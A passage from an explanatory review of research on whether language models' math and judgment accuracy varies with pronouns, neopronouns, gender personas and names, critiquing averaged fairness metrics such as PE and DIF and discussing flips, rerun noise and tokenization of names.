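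Neopronouns account for most of the difference. Most large models were more than 90 percent accurate with "he" and "she", and the best ones were also that accurate with "they". Shan and colleagues write that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 50 percent on neopronouns, but their averages suggest that two models did. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75 percent over all the pronouns and GPT-4o averaged 73 percent. Even if both were perfect with "he", "she" and "they", they must have averaged more than 60 percent on the other eight. So stronger models seem to be improving on neopronouns too, from a much lower starting point.

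Some of the failures occur because the model avoids using a pronoun. When a prompt said that an auditor would read a book "by emself", GPT-4o continued that the auditor would "provide feedback independently", which is good English but contains no pronoun. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had none. A model can't avoid pronouns this way in the test by Tang and colleagues, because the prompt lists the forms and leaves a blank to fill.

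A model can avoid a character's pronoun without losing accuracy on math problems. In the "xe" variant of the pencil problem, it can write out the two calculations without mentioning the buyer. It can even write "He has 33 pencils left", which misgenders the character but still counts as correct. At most, the model has to recognize that "xe" refers to the person with the pencils.

In separate tests, Gautam found models about 20 points less accurate at supplying the right pronoun than at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The tests used different texts, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but it makes sense that supplying a pronoun is harder. The model must identify the person, recall which pronouns that person uses and choose the correct form. A math problem requires at most the first of these steps.

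The PE test makes even that step easy, because each problem names only one person. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could reuse a pronoun that an earlier sentence had introduced, such as "her" for an accountant. Adding one sentence about someone else with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 points on average. Two human readers got 99.8 percent right with up to five such sentences. Those models are now old, and the task was to supply a pronoun, so the result may not carry over to arithmetic. But a problem in which "he" gives pencils to "xe" would be a much harder test of the capability argument than one that mentions only "xe".

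### What to expect from stronger models

If models treat pronouns equally because they are capable, the gaps between pronouns should keep shrinking as models improve, in percentage points as well as in PE, and neopronouns should stop lowering accuracy. But scores would also converge if GSM8K became too easy. Harder problems could separate the two explanations, such as a set of competition problems of which a strong model solves only half. The model should still do about equally well with "he" and "xe" if ability explains the equality, but the gaps should return if its high PE came from easy problems.

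Nobody appears to have published PE test results for models released in 2026. Shan and colleagues tested most of the proprietary models between July and September 2024, and added Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLaMA 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025. Their results are several model generations old, and the prediction about stronger models is still untested.

The nearest equivalent is *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which tests 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. It uses men's and women's names instead of pronouns, and yes-or-no logic questions instead of math. One question is whether someone who "must" be at a party will probably be there. Accuracy with men's and women's names differed by 0.6 points on average across all the models. The difference was 0.6 points for Opus 4.7 and 1.1 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini had one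 of the largest differences, 2 or 3 points in favor of women's names (the paper's text and table give different figures).

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each got only about 75 percent of the answers right, so the test was hard enough for names to make a difference. These small gaps therefore support the view that capable models treat men and women alike, though they don't show how models treat neopronouns.

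Whether ability is the cause is less clear. Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model that answered "yes" to most questions regardless of the logic, had a gender gap of only 0.1 points. Sonnet 4.6 lost 61 points when the questions used "not correct" or "not valid" instead of "incorrect" or "invalid". The "not" versions can sound like requests for agreement, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a model this sensitive to phrasing isn't ignoring irrelevant wording in general. It may treat men's and women's names alike because both are common and neither affects the question, in which case the result wouldn't extend to a rare word such as "xyr".

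Equal accuracy across pronouns in math does not imply equal accuracy in other tasks. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that changing a nonbinary marker to a male or female one usually made models' moral judgments more accurate. A moral judgment depends on how the model interprets the person and the situation, whereas the answer to a math word problem is the same whoever the person is.

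## The case that equal averages hide gender sensitivity

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems twice, once with "he" and once with "she". It solves 80 each time, so its two accuracies are equal and its PE is a perfect 1. The table shows one way this could happen.

| | Solved with "she" | Failed with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with "he" | 70 | 10 |
| Failed with "he" | 10 | 10 |

The model solves ten problems only with "he" and ten others only with "she". These 20 problems are *flips*, meaning the model solves them in one variant and fails them in the other. A fifth of its results change with the pronoun, but no score calculated from the two averages can reveal these changes.

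If a model solves b of n problems only with "he" and c only with "she", its accuracy gap is (b − c) / n, while the share of problems that flip is (b + c) / n. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, and PE depends only on gaps.

Stereotypes could produce flips that cancel out. A model might do slightly better on a football problem about "him" and on a sewing problem about "her", and the two effects would even out over a mixed set of problems. A pupil who asks about only one of these topics would still be affected. But flips can also have nothing to do with gender, because any small change of wording, or a rerun with random sampling, can change the answer to a problem that the model only sometimes gets right.

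Equal averages can hide fewer differences when accuracy is high. If a model solves 80 out of 100 problems with each of two pronouns, it fails 20 with each, so at most 40 problems can switch between right and wrong when the pronoun changes. The maximum is 16 if the model solves 92 and 2 if it solves 99. Testing more pronouns raises the maximum. A model that solves 92 problems with each of eleven pronouns has 11 × 8 = 88 failures, and if those all fell on different problems, it would solve only 12 of the 100 with every pronoun.

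### What the math test shows problem by problem

In an appendix to their paper, Shan and colleagues looked for flips. For each model, they checked which of the eleven versions of each problem it solved and counted how many of the 100 problems fell into each of seven categories.

| Category | A problem counts if the model solves |
|---|---|
| Binary pronouns correct (any) | the "he" version, the "she" version or both |
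| Neutral pronoun correct | the "they" version |
| Neopronouns correct (any) | at least one of the eight neopronoun versions |
| Fully consistent | all eleven versions |
| Fully inconsistent | none of the versions |
| Binary or neutral correct but neopronouns wrong | a version with "he", "she" or "they", but not the neopronoun versions |
| Inconsistent binary | exactly one of the "he" and "she" versions |

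The categories overlap, so the counts for a model can add up to more than 100. For example, a problem that the model solves with every pronoun except "she" belongs to four categories. The name "fully inconsistent" is also confusing, because a model that fails all eleven versions of a problem performs the same on each.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more than 80 of the 100 problems in all eleven versions. Given its average accuracy of 92 percent, that number could have been anywhere from 12 to 92, so the model was nearly as consistent as possible. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also solved many problems in every version. GPT-2, LLaMA 2, Zephyr and Vicuna often failed all eleven versions of a problem.

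Gemini 2.0 Flash still had some flips. Suppose it solved 85 problems in all eleven versions, which accounts for 935 correct answers. An average accuracy of 92 percent means about 1,012 correct answers out of 1,100, which leaves 77 for the other 15 problems. None of those 15 can have more than ten correct versions, so at least eight of them must have flipped. (This assumes that both published figures describe the same runs.)

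The appendix also reports two patterns that suggest sensitivity to gender. A few models solved some problems with "he" but not "she", or the reverse. Several, including some of the strongest, solved problems with a common pronoun but failed the same problems with neopronouns. Shan and colleagues take this second pattern as a sign that a model understands the calculation but gets the answer wrong because of an unfamiliar word.

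The he/she count doesn't show which pronoun did better, because it adds b and c together. Ten mismatches could be ten problems that the model solved only with "he", which would be a 10-point accuracy gap, or five in each direction, which would be no gap.

Shan and colleagues conclude in the main text that stronger models "treat all pronouns fairly", but in the more cautious appendix they write that low variance across pronouns "does not necessarily indicate fairness" and that "truly pronoun-agnostic reasoning remains rare". "Rare" seems too strong for a model that solves more than 80 problems out of 100 with every pronoun, unless it means that almost no model is consistent on every problem. The main text's conclusion is too strong in the other direction, because averages cannot rule out that a model solves some problems with one pronoun but not with another.

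#### Eight chances against two

The "any correct" categories favor neopronouns. A model gets credit for a problem if it solves at least one version, and each problem has two versions with "he" or "she" but eight with neopronouns. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each version of a hard problem, independently. It would get credit 75 percent of the time with "he" and "she", and 99.6 percent of the time with neopronouns.

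The imbalance is large enough to hide a serious disadvantage. If the chance of success with each neopronoun drops to 30 percent while "he" and "she" stay at 50 percent, the model solves at least one neopronoun version 94 percent of the time. Its neopronoun count is then higher than its he/she count, even though it does much worse with every neopronoun.

Shan and colleagues have a category for problems that a model solves with a common pronoun but fails with neopronouns, but they do not specify whether the model must fail all eight neopronoun versions. If it must, the category is strict enough to miss a model that fails with seven neopronouns and succeeds with the eighth. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for the pattern if the model had a 50 percent chance of solving each version, because it would fail all eight only once in 256 attempts. Luck is a better explanation on much harder problems.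 With a 10 percent chance of solving each version, a model would show the pattern about 12 percent of the time even if the pronoun made no difference.

Comparing pronouns in pairs would avoid both issues. For "he" and "xe", a tester would give the model each math problem once with each pronoun, then count the problems it solves only with "he" and those it solves only with "xe". The sum of the two counts is the number of flips, and the larger count shows which pronoun the model does better with.

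### Gendered personas and random strings

Shan and colleagues sampled answers at a high temperature, so some of their flips must come from random variation. Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, removed most of that variation by using the equivalent of temperature zero. They also tested whether meaningless words affect accuracy as much as real identities do. But they changed the model's persona, not the character in the problem.

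Yin and Huang tested eight openly available models on the first 1,000 problems in the test portion of GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. In the baseline prompt, they told each model that it was "a helpful American assistant" and that its responses should closely embody its identity. For each of 21 identities, covering race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, they inserted a term such as "Female" before "American". The table shows how many of the 1,000 problems each model answered correctly with the baseline prompt and with each of the three gender personas.

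| Model | Baseline | Female | Male | Non-binary | DIF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 350 | 336 | 355 | 342 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 355 | 353 | 364 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 606 | 606 | 603 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 296 | 300 | 265 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 593 | 599 | 599 | 91.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 252 | 267 | 231 | 68.5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 362 | 359 | 367 | 356 | 89.9 |
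| Gemma | 472 | 474 | 476 | 466 | 91.4 |

The male persona scored higher than the female one in six models, tied in one and scored slightly lower in one. The non-binary persona scored lowest in five models but highest in Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models answered 415 problems correctly with the male persona, 409 with the female and 403 with the non-binary, compared with 412 at baseline. These differences are at most about 1 percentage point.

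Two models account for most of the non-binary disadvantage. Llama 3.2 3B lost 37 correct answers with the non-binary persona, and Mistral 7B lost 27. Mistral's baseline of 258 correct answers is barely above what guessing would produce if each question has four options, so its losses may have little to do with arithmetic. A model can also score below the guessing rate by failing to give a usable answer.

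The two largest models had almost no gender gap, even though they answered only about 60 percent of the problems correctly, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. The published PE averages leave out this middle range of accuracy. These results fit the view that capable models are equally accurate for each gender, at least on average.

#### The DIF score

DIF stands for *Demographic Implicit Fairness*. Call the baseline number of correct answers s₀ and the number for each identity sᵢ. The calculation has two steps:

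1. For each identity, take the distance from the baseline as a fraction of the baseline, |s₀ − sᵢ| / s₀, and average these fractions over all identities. The result is the bias.
2. Convert the bias into a score: DIF = 100 × (1 − √bias).

A DIF score of 100 means that no identity changed the number of correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, the number of correct answers under the 21 identities differed from the baseline of 350 by an average of 4.1, so the bias is 4.1 / 350 = 0.012. Its square root is 0.109, which gives a DIF score of 89.1.

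Yin and Huang added the square root to make small differences easier to see. An average deviation of 1 percent lowers the score to 90, and a 4 percent deviation lowers it to 80. Similar variation looks much smaller in PE, where a CV of 1 percent gives a score of 0.99. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that models are far less fair with personas than with pronouns.

Like PE, DIF compares totals, so it can miss changes on individual problems. Llama 3.1 70B answered 606 problems correctly with the female persona and 606 with the male persona. These may be the same problems, or as many as 788 problems may have flipped between right and wrong. When the totals differ, the gap gives only the minimum number of flips. Llama 3 8B's totals for the male and female personas differ by 19, so at least 19 problems flipped, but there could be many more flips in both directions.

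#### Identities that mean nothing

Inserting any word into a prompt can change a model's answers, whatever the word means. To account for this, Yin and Huang created a *null control*, a change of the same form that carries no gender or other identity. They replaced the identities with random strings of characters and recalculated the bias. If "Female" and a random string shift accuracy equally, there is no reason to attribute the shift to the meaning of "Female".

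Yin and Huang found that real identities shifted accuracy significantly more than random strings did in four of the eight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. They found no significant difference in the other four.

This is good evidence that some models respond to the meaning of an identity while solving math problems, but it isn't specific to gender. The test combines 21 identities, only three of which are genders. In each of the four models, the gender personas changed the number of correct answers less on average than the other 18 did. The average change was 14 problems for gender and 28 for the rest in Mistral 7B, 15 and 36 in Llama 3.2 3B, 4 and 9 in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 3 and 4 in Llama 3.3 70B. These averages are calculated from the published counts and are not in the paper. Race, religion or disability could therefore account for the significant result.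 For example, Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 302 correct answers to 165 with the persona "physically disabled".

Llama 3 8B is the reverse case. Its female persona lost 14 correct answers, more than any of the other 20 identities, and its gap between male and female, 19 problems in 1,000, was the largest of the eight models. But its identities as a whole did not shift accuracy significantly more than random strings did. A test that compared only the gender personas with random strings might find an effect, or it might show that a gap of this size is not unusual for a one-word change.

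Yin and Huang also repeated the test at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, taking the most common of three answers to each question. The scores varied without a clear pattern. Llama 3.2 3B's DIF was 76.9 at a temperature of 0.2, 53.5 at 0.6 and 62.6 at 0.8. Random sampling can evidently change a fairness score by more than most models differ from each other, even with 1,000 problems and a majority vote.

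More accurate models tended to have less bias. Yin and Huang suggest that this bias is a flaw in reasoning, since a model should be able to ignore irrelevant information. The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly more accurate than Llama 3 8B but has a lower DIF.

The study varies the gender of a persona rather than of a character in the word problem, so it is better evidence of how to run a gender swap test than of what such a test would find.

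### "A man" and "a woman" in comparison problems

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, changed the character instead. Their benchmark, MathComp, contains 300 problems that each describe two people and ask whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. In one example, both people clean for 8 hours on Monday. The first then cleans half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, while the second does the reverse. Both spend 8 + 4 + 16 = 28 hours, so the answer is "equal".

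The benchmark mainly tests whether the wording of the question steers the answer. Shafiei and colleagues wrote 14 versions of each prompt. Some asked a neutral question, others asked directly whether one person spent "more", "less" or an "equal" amount, and others added a suggestive remark, such as a statement that a person often spends more. The question or remark came before or after the problem. Models tended to give the answer the wording suggested, even when it was wrong.

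To study gender, Shafiei and colleagues called the first person "a person" and the second "a man" or "a woman". They ran this part on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero and told the models to answer in one word. The next table shows how many answers Sonnet got wrong when the prompt ended with a neutral question. The counts are calculated from the published error rates.

| Sonnet's wrong answer | Second person is "a man" | Second person is "a woman" |
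|---|---|---|
| "more" | 69 | 80 |
| "less" | 28 | 32 |
| "equal" | 87 | 70 |
| All wrong answers, out of 300 | 184 | 182 |

Sonnet's results are the clearest example of an average that hides a difference. Its accuracy was 39 percent for both a man and a woman, but it wrongly answered "equal" 17 more times for a man and wrongly answered "more" 11 more times for a woman. Its answer must have changed on at least 17 problems. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can explain little of that.

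The same is true over all 14 wordings, where Sonnet's accuracy was about 41 percent with "a man" and 40 percent with "a woman". Sonnet wrongly answered "more" for the woman more often than for the man in 10 of the wordings, less often in three and equally often in one. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite tendency, making this error more often for the man in 11 of the 14. The largest difference came when the final question asked about "less", with error rates of 46 percent for a man and 28 percent for a woman. A stereotype that women spend more time or money would therefore not explain both models' errors.

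Shafiei and colleagues also compared these results with a standard version that used neither phrase. They conclude that mentioning a person's gender or race often makes models more likely to wrongly answer "more". Averaged over the 14 wordings, Sonnet's rate of wrong "more" answers was 25 percent in the standard version, 34 percent with "a man" and 36 percent with "a woman". Most of the increase therefore appeared with both genders, and the rates for men and women differed by only 2 points. The gendered version also replaced the first person's label with "a person", and the study had no null control such as "a neighbor". The increase may therefore come from describing people differently rather than from gender.

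The problems cover ten topics, which allows a rough test of whether stereotypes cause flips that cancel out. Sonnet's wrong "more" answers for women were especially common in personal care, which includes haircuts and cosmetics. A stereotype would produce this pattern, but so could a few chance answers, because the benchmark has only 18 personal care problems.

These results are closer to the PE test than the persona results are, because the gender belongs to a character in a math problem. The main difference is that the model had to answer in one word. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over the 14 wordings was only about 33 to 34 percent, roughly what guessing among three options would give. A model that must answer immediately can't work through the problem first, so a word like "woman" could easily influence its answer.

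Wording affects models less when they write out their steps. When Shafiei and colleagues let models reason freely before answering, most of the error rates in each direction fell below 30 percent. They did not repeat the gender comparison with reasoning, so nobody knows how much of the gender difference would have remained. The PE test lets models write out their steps, as do most real uses of a chatbot for math homework. MathComp also has no nonbinary characters, so it provides no evidence about neopronouns.

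### Moral judgments and pain ratings

Averages can hide much larger effects in tasks that call for judgment. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* took 550 sentences about what someone deserves, such as a raise for working hard, and rewrote each one to be about different people. Nine models classified every version as fair or unfair. Human labelers had marked half of the original sentences as fair, and accuracy was the share of the models' verdicts that matched the human labels.

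The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, had an accuracy of 0.737 on problems about nonbinary people, 0.746 on those about men and 0.766 on those about women. Only the difference between nonbinary people and women was statistically significant. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that gender mattered little.

The verdicts themselves changed far more. Grok 4 called a sentence fair 29.5 percentage points more often when it was about a nonbinary person than when it was about a man. Accuracy barely moved because the extra leniency helped on the fair sentences and hurt on the unfair ones. Combining the published figures, the model got about 29 more of every 100 fair sentences right for nonbinary people than for men, and about 30 more of every 100 unfair sentences wrong. (The paper gives the same 29.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.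 For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 9.8 points.)

This shows that accuracies can be nearly equal even when a model responds strongly to gender. It is much weaker evidence about arithmetic. When a task has two possible verdicts, a preference for one corrects some errors and causes others, so accuracy can stay nearly the same. Something similar can happen with the three possible answers in MathComp. But a math problem that asks for a number has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so a bias toward particular answers would mostly lower accuracy. Changes from right to wrong on some problems could still cancel out changes from wrong to right on others, but not because of a general preference for one verdict.

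Some of the nonbinary sentences also contained more than a pronoun. One began "They, a non-binary person, deserve", which is longer and more awkward than "She deserves". The extra wording may cause part of the effect.

A study of medical judgments found almost no sensitivity to gender, either in the averages or in individual answers. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in pain and had them rate the pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to give an opioid. They changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

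Young and Matthews compared each kind of patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. After they corrected for the number of comparisons in the whole study, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant. Pain ratings for women were not consistently higher or lower than those for men. The evidence on opioids is weaker because they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the smaller of their two experiments.

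They also checked for the equivalent of flips, and compared them with *rerun noise*, the changes that occur when a model receives the same prompt again. For example, they tested Ministral-3, a small model from the French company Mistral. When the prompt stated race and sex, changing the patient's identity changed the model's decision about strong opioids 18.8 percent of the time, while rerunning the same prompt changed it 17.1 percent of the time. Across all models and questions, a new identity changed the answer more often than a rerun did by a median of only 0.5 percentage points, and by 4.2 points at most.

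Counting how many answers flip when gender is swapped can be misleading without also measuring how many change on a simple rerun. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. Other researchers found that rerunning unchanged medical prompts altered between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of decisions across six models. The tasks differ, so one range can't be subtracted from the other, but they show that a flip rate of 10 or 20 percent may include no gender effect.

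The pain study is limited evidence about math. Its questions have no single right answer, its patients are all men or women, and its comparison with the variation between reruns combines race and sex. The pain ratings also had little room to change, because symptoms explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in ratings on the larger set of cases. A neopronoun in a difficult calculation could have a larger effect.

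The comparison with rerun noise would work just as well for math. Shan and colleagues could use their four runs to count how often a model's result on the same problem differs between "he" and "xe", and how often it differs between two runs with "he". If the result changes clearly more often between pronouns than between reruns, the model is sensitive to the pronoun, even if its average accuracy is the same for both.

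## What happens when only the names change

Researchers have often changed the names in GSM8K problems, usually to test whether models reason or recall text they have seen before. Changing only the names tends to shift accuracy by a percentage point or two. Nobody appears to have published separate accuracies for men's and women's names in math problems, so it isn't known how much of that shift comes from gender.

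### New names and new numbers in GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known experiment, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, making 50 sets of 100 problems that need the same reasoning as the originals. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. All but two models ran at the equivalent of temperature zero, so random sampling explains little of the difference in accuracy between sets.

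Accuracy varied considerably when both names and numbers changed. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the difference was about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. GPT-4o varied less, averaging 94.9 percent with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the names and the numbers separately. Accuracy varied when only the names changed, but less than when only the numbers changed, and accuracy on the original problems was close to the middle of the names-only results. Changing the numbers also lowered average accuracy. The paper charts the names-only spread without giving exact figures. But in almost every model, the spread was smallest when only the names changed and largest when both changed, so the standard deviation for names alone was probably below 1.9 points for GPT-4o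 and below 3 points for Gemma 2 9B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues call even this spread in accuracy "striking and concerning", because a pupil who understands the math would do equally well whatever the character is called. Other researchers dispute whether the drop in accuracy from the original problems is statistically significant. The "names" that Mirzadeh and colleagues changed also included places, foods and currencies, so people's names may account for only part of the variation.

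They did not sort the names by gender, so their results don't measure a gender effect and only loosely limit how large it could be. Suppose women's names lower a model's accuracy by 10 points, and by chance one set of 100 problems has 55 women in it and another has 45. The two sets would differ by only 1 point, so a large gender gap could exist even if accuracy varied little between sets. For strong models, overall accuracy gives a tighter limit. If half of GPT-4o's problems had been about women and all its errors had been on those, its accuracy would have been 100 percent for men and about 90 percent for women. The gap therefore can't have been much more than 10 points, but it could still have been large.

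### Names, foods and currencies from six countries

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They kept the numbers and replaced 54 kinds of cultural detail, most often names, currencies and foods. In one problem, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell sai bhaji, a local dish. Each of 14 models tried every problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right.

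Accuracy fell in all 84 combinations of model and country. The average drop ranged from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never lost more than 1.1 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost between 3.5 and 5.9.

Karim and colleagues checked whether these drops could be chance using McNemar's test, which counts only the problems whose result changed. If the new details made no difference, about as many problems should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The split was uneven enough to be significant at the usual 5 percent level in 51 of the 84 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba, a model trained on Middle Eastern and South Asian text, had no significant drops. The table shows some of the counts.

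| Model and version | Right only on the original | Right only on the adapted version | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Haiti | 20 | 17 | 0.3 points |
| Mistral Saba, Pakistan | 48 | 45 | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4o, Pakistan | 45 | 21 | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pakistan | 46 | 11 | 2.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Somalia | 185 | 114 | 5.9 points |
| Phi-3 Medium, Solomon Islands | 161 | 86 | 6.3 points |

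Results changed on many more problems than the drops in accuracy suggest. In the Somali version, Llama 3.1 8B's result changed on 299 of the 1,198 problems, or a quarter. Some of these changes must be random variation between runs, since the models ran at their default settings. Karim and colleagues did not measure that variation by comparing two sets of answers to the same original problems.

People's names probably cause little of the overall drop. Karim and colleagues checked which details appeared in the problems that models got wrong. Money and businesses featured in 35 percent of all problems but 45 percent of the errors, and food and drink in 14 percent of problems but 22 percent of errors. People and their roles featured in 91 percent of problems and 89 percent of errors. This evidence is indirect because almost every problem includes a name, so there are few without one to compare.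 Problems about money may also be harder in any country.

The individual errors support the same conclusion. GPT-4o read a price of 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde, but handled 0.1 dollars correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took "gorgor", the Somali word that replaced "bird", to mean a giraffe and gave each one four legs. In another problem, a man treats his wife to a trip, and the model must infer that they need two plane tickets. When the wife became a "jija", or brother-in-law, models counted only one ticket. This is a mistake about family relationships rather than arithmetic, and some human readers might make it too.

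The replacements also didn't always preserve gender. Peter became Yusra, usually a woman's name. In a Moldovan version, Amalia, Megan and Dior became Aleksandr, Nicolae and d'Albert, but the text still said that mowing the lawn "took her 4 hours". Clashing gender cues had the largest effect on one of the AI tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested, so they may have caused some errors here as well. Karim and colleagues could check this by comparing problems in which the name and pronoun agree with problems in which they clash, but they haven't published such a comparison.

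### Names-only results for newer models

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of names more cleanly and tested several models from 2025 and 2026. They made templates from 248 problems in MGSM, a multilingual version of part of GSM8K, and filled each with five different sets of names. They set the temperature to 0.1 and turned off or minimized the models' extended reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy in English.

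| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3 | 80.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 84.7 | 87.7 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy in English for 14 of the 17 models given this part of the test, usually by 1 to 2 percentage points. Changing the numbers nearly always lowered it more. Xu and colleagues conclude that names barely matter, which is fair when names are compared with numbers. The effect looks larger when measured by error rate. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 2.0 percent to 3.6 percent, although that is a difference of only about four problems in 248.

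The new names don't easily explain the two exceptions at the bottom of the table. Qwen 3 32B lost 4.4 points with new names, but it recovered to 87.3 percent when the problems also had an irrelevant sentence. Gemma 2 27B lost almost 10 points in English and gained almost 6 in Chinese.

Part of the usual drop in accuracy may come from memorization, because the original problems have been public for years and models may have seen them with their answers. Any change to a problem makes a memorized answer less useful. Familiarity with the names could matter too. The old Chinese problems used English names spelled out in Chinese, and when Xu and colleagues replaced them with real Chinese names, accuracy rose for 14 of the 17 models. But in French, local names lowered accuracy for 16 of the 17 models, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

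The templates mark each blank as a man's or a woman's name and fill it only with names of that gender, so these results do not measure the effect of changing a character's gender. The drops in the table show that a name can affect accuracy for reasons other than gender. Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for men's and women's names.

They also did not run the names-only test on GPT-5. The nearest result for that model comes from *MathRobust-LV*, in which Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 harder problems, of high-school and competition level, four times each. Each version had new names, a new story and new letters for the unknowns, but the same numbers and answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 96.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.2 points, while that of the small OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell by 11.5 points.

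Changing all of the surface wording moved the average accuracy of the strongest models of 2025 by less than a percentage point, so changing only the names probably has little effect on average. The effect on individual problems could be larger if gains on some offset losses on others. Nobody appears to have run either test on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why a name can matter when its gender doesn't

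Swapping two names of the same gender can change a model's answer. *You are grounded!* (2020) tested this with 26 question templates, each with blanks for two names. The researchers filled the blanks with names of the same gender, then swapped them and counted how often the answer changed. All the models trained on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, were significantly affected. Models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence means, mostly were not, perhaps because that dataset uses many names interchangeably. These models are much older than today's chatbots, but the experiment shows why a difference in answers between Mark and Maria is weak evidence of a gender effect, since the answers might differ just as much between Mark and Paul.

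One reason is that the *tokenizer*, the software that cuts text into tokens for the model, splits some names but not others. It may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", so the model has to build the second name from pieces. When Karim and colleagues replaced Amalia, Megan and Dior with the three Moldovan names, that problem grew from 104 tokens to 109.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined how 12 tokenizers split almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12. Common names, short names and men's names were more likely to be a single token. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8 percent of men's names and 25.7 percent of women's were a single token in at least one tokenizer. Adjusted for frequency, length and ethnicity, the odds were still 3.36 times as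 high for men's names. The gap was wider when names were also grouped by ethnicity, ranging from 12.1 percent for names typical of Black women to 64.8 percent for names typical of White men.

A tester who picks men's and women's names at random could mistake an effect of tokenization for an effect of gender. The tokenizer will split the women's names into several tokens more often, so if the model is less accurate on problems with split names, the gender of the names will appear to be the cause.

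Models also tend to have weaker learned associations with rare names, since they have seen them in fewer contexts. Nayeem and Rafiei looked for this kind of difference inside three small models. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair for gender, ethnicity, frequency and length. They then measured how much probability the model gave to words that fit the task partway through its computation. For a fellowship applicant, "excellent" counted as favorable and "lacking" as unfavorable. For a patient, "worried" and "ill" counted as signs of greater concern.

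Averaged over the three models, single-token names made these words more prominent than split names did in all four tasks (fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending). The effect was large in Qwen3-4B and slight in Llama 3.1 8B. In Ministral-3-3B, it disappeared for fellowships and reversed for lending. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that splitting names into several tokens may not be the cause, because a model may have seen single-token names more often in training.

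Their study only partly tested gender. It compared how tokenizers split men's and women's names, but in the experiments on the models' internals, both names in a pair had the same gender. The effect of splitting appeared for both men's and women's names, and was larger for women's names in the fellowship and hiring tasks. None of the tasks was math, and none had a right answer. It is therefore unknown whether "Emilee" makes a pencil problem harder than "Emily". This seems unlikely with one character, because the name hardly matters for solving the problem, but a model might mix up the characters more easily in a story with three unfamiliar names.

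### How to compare men's and women's names

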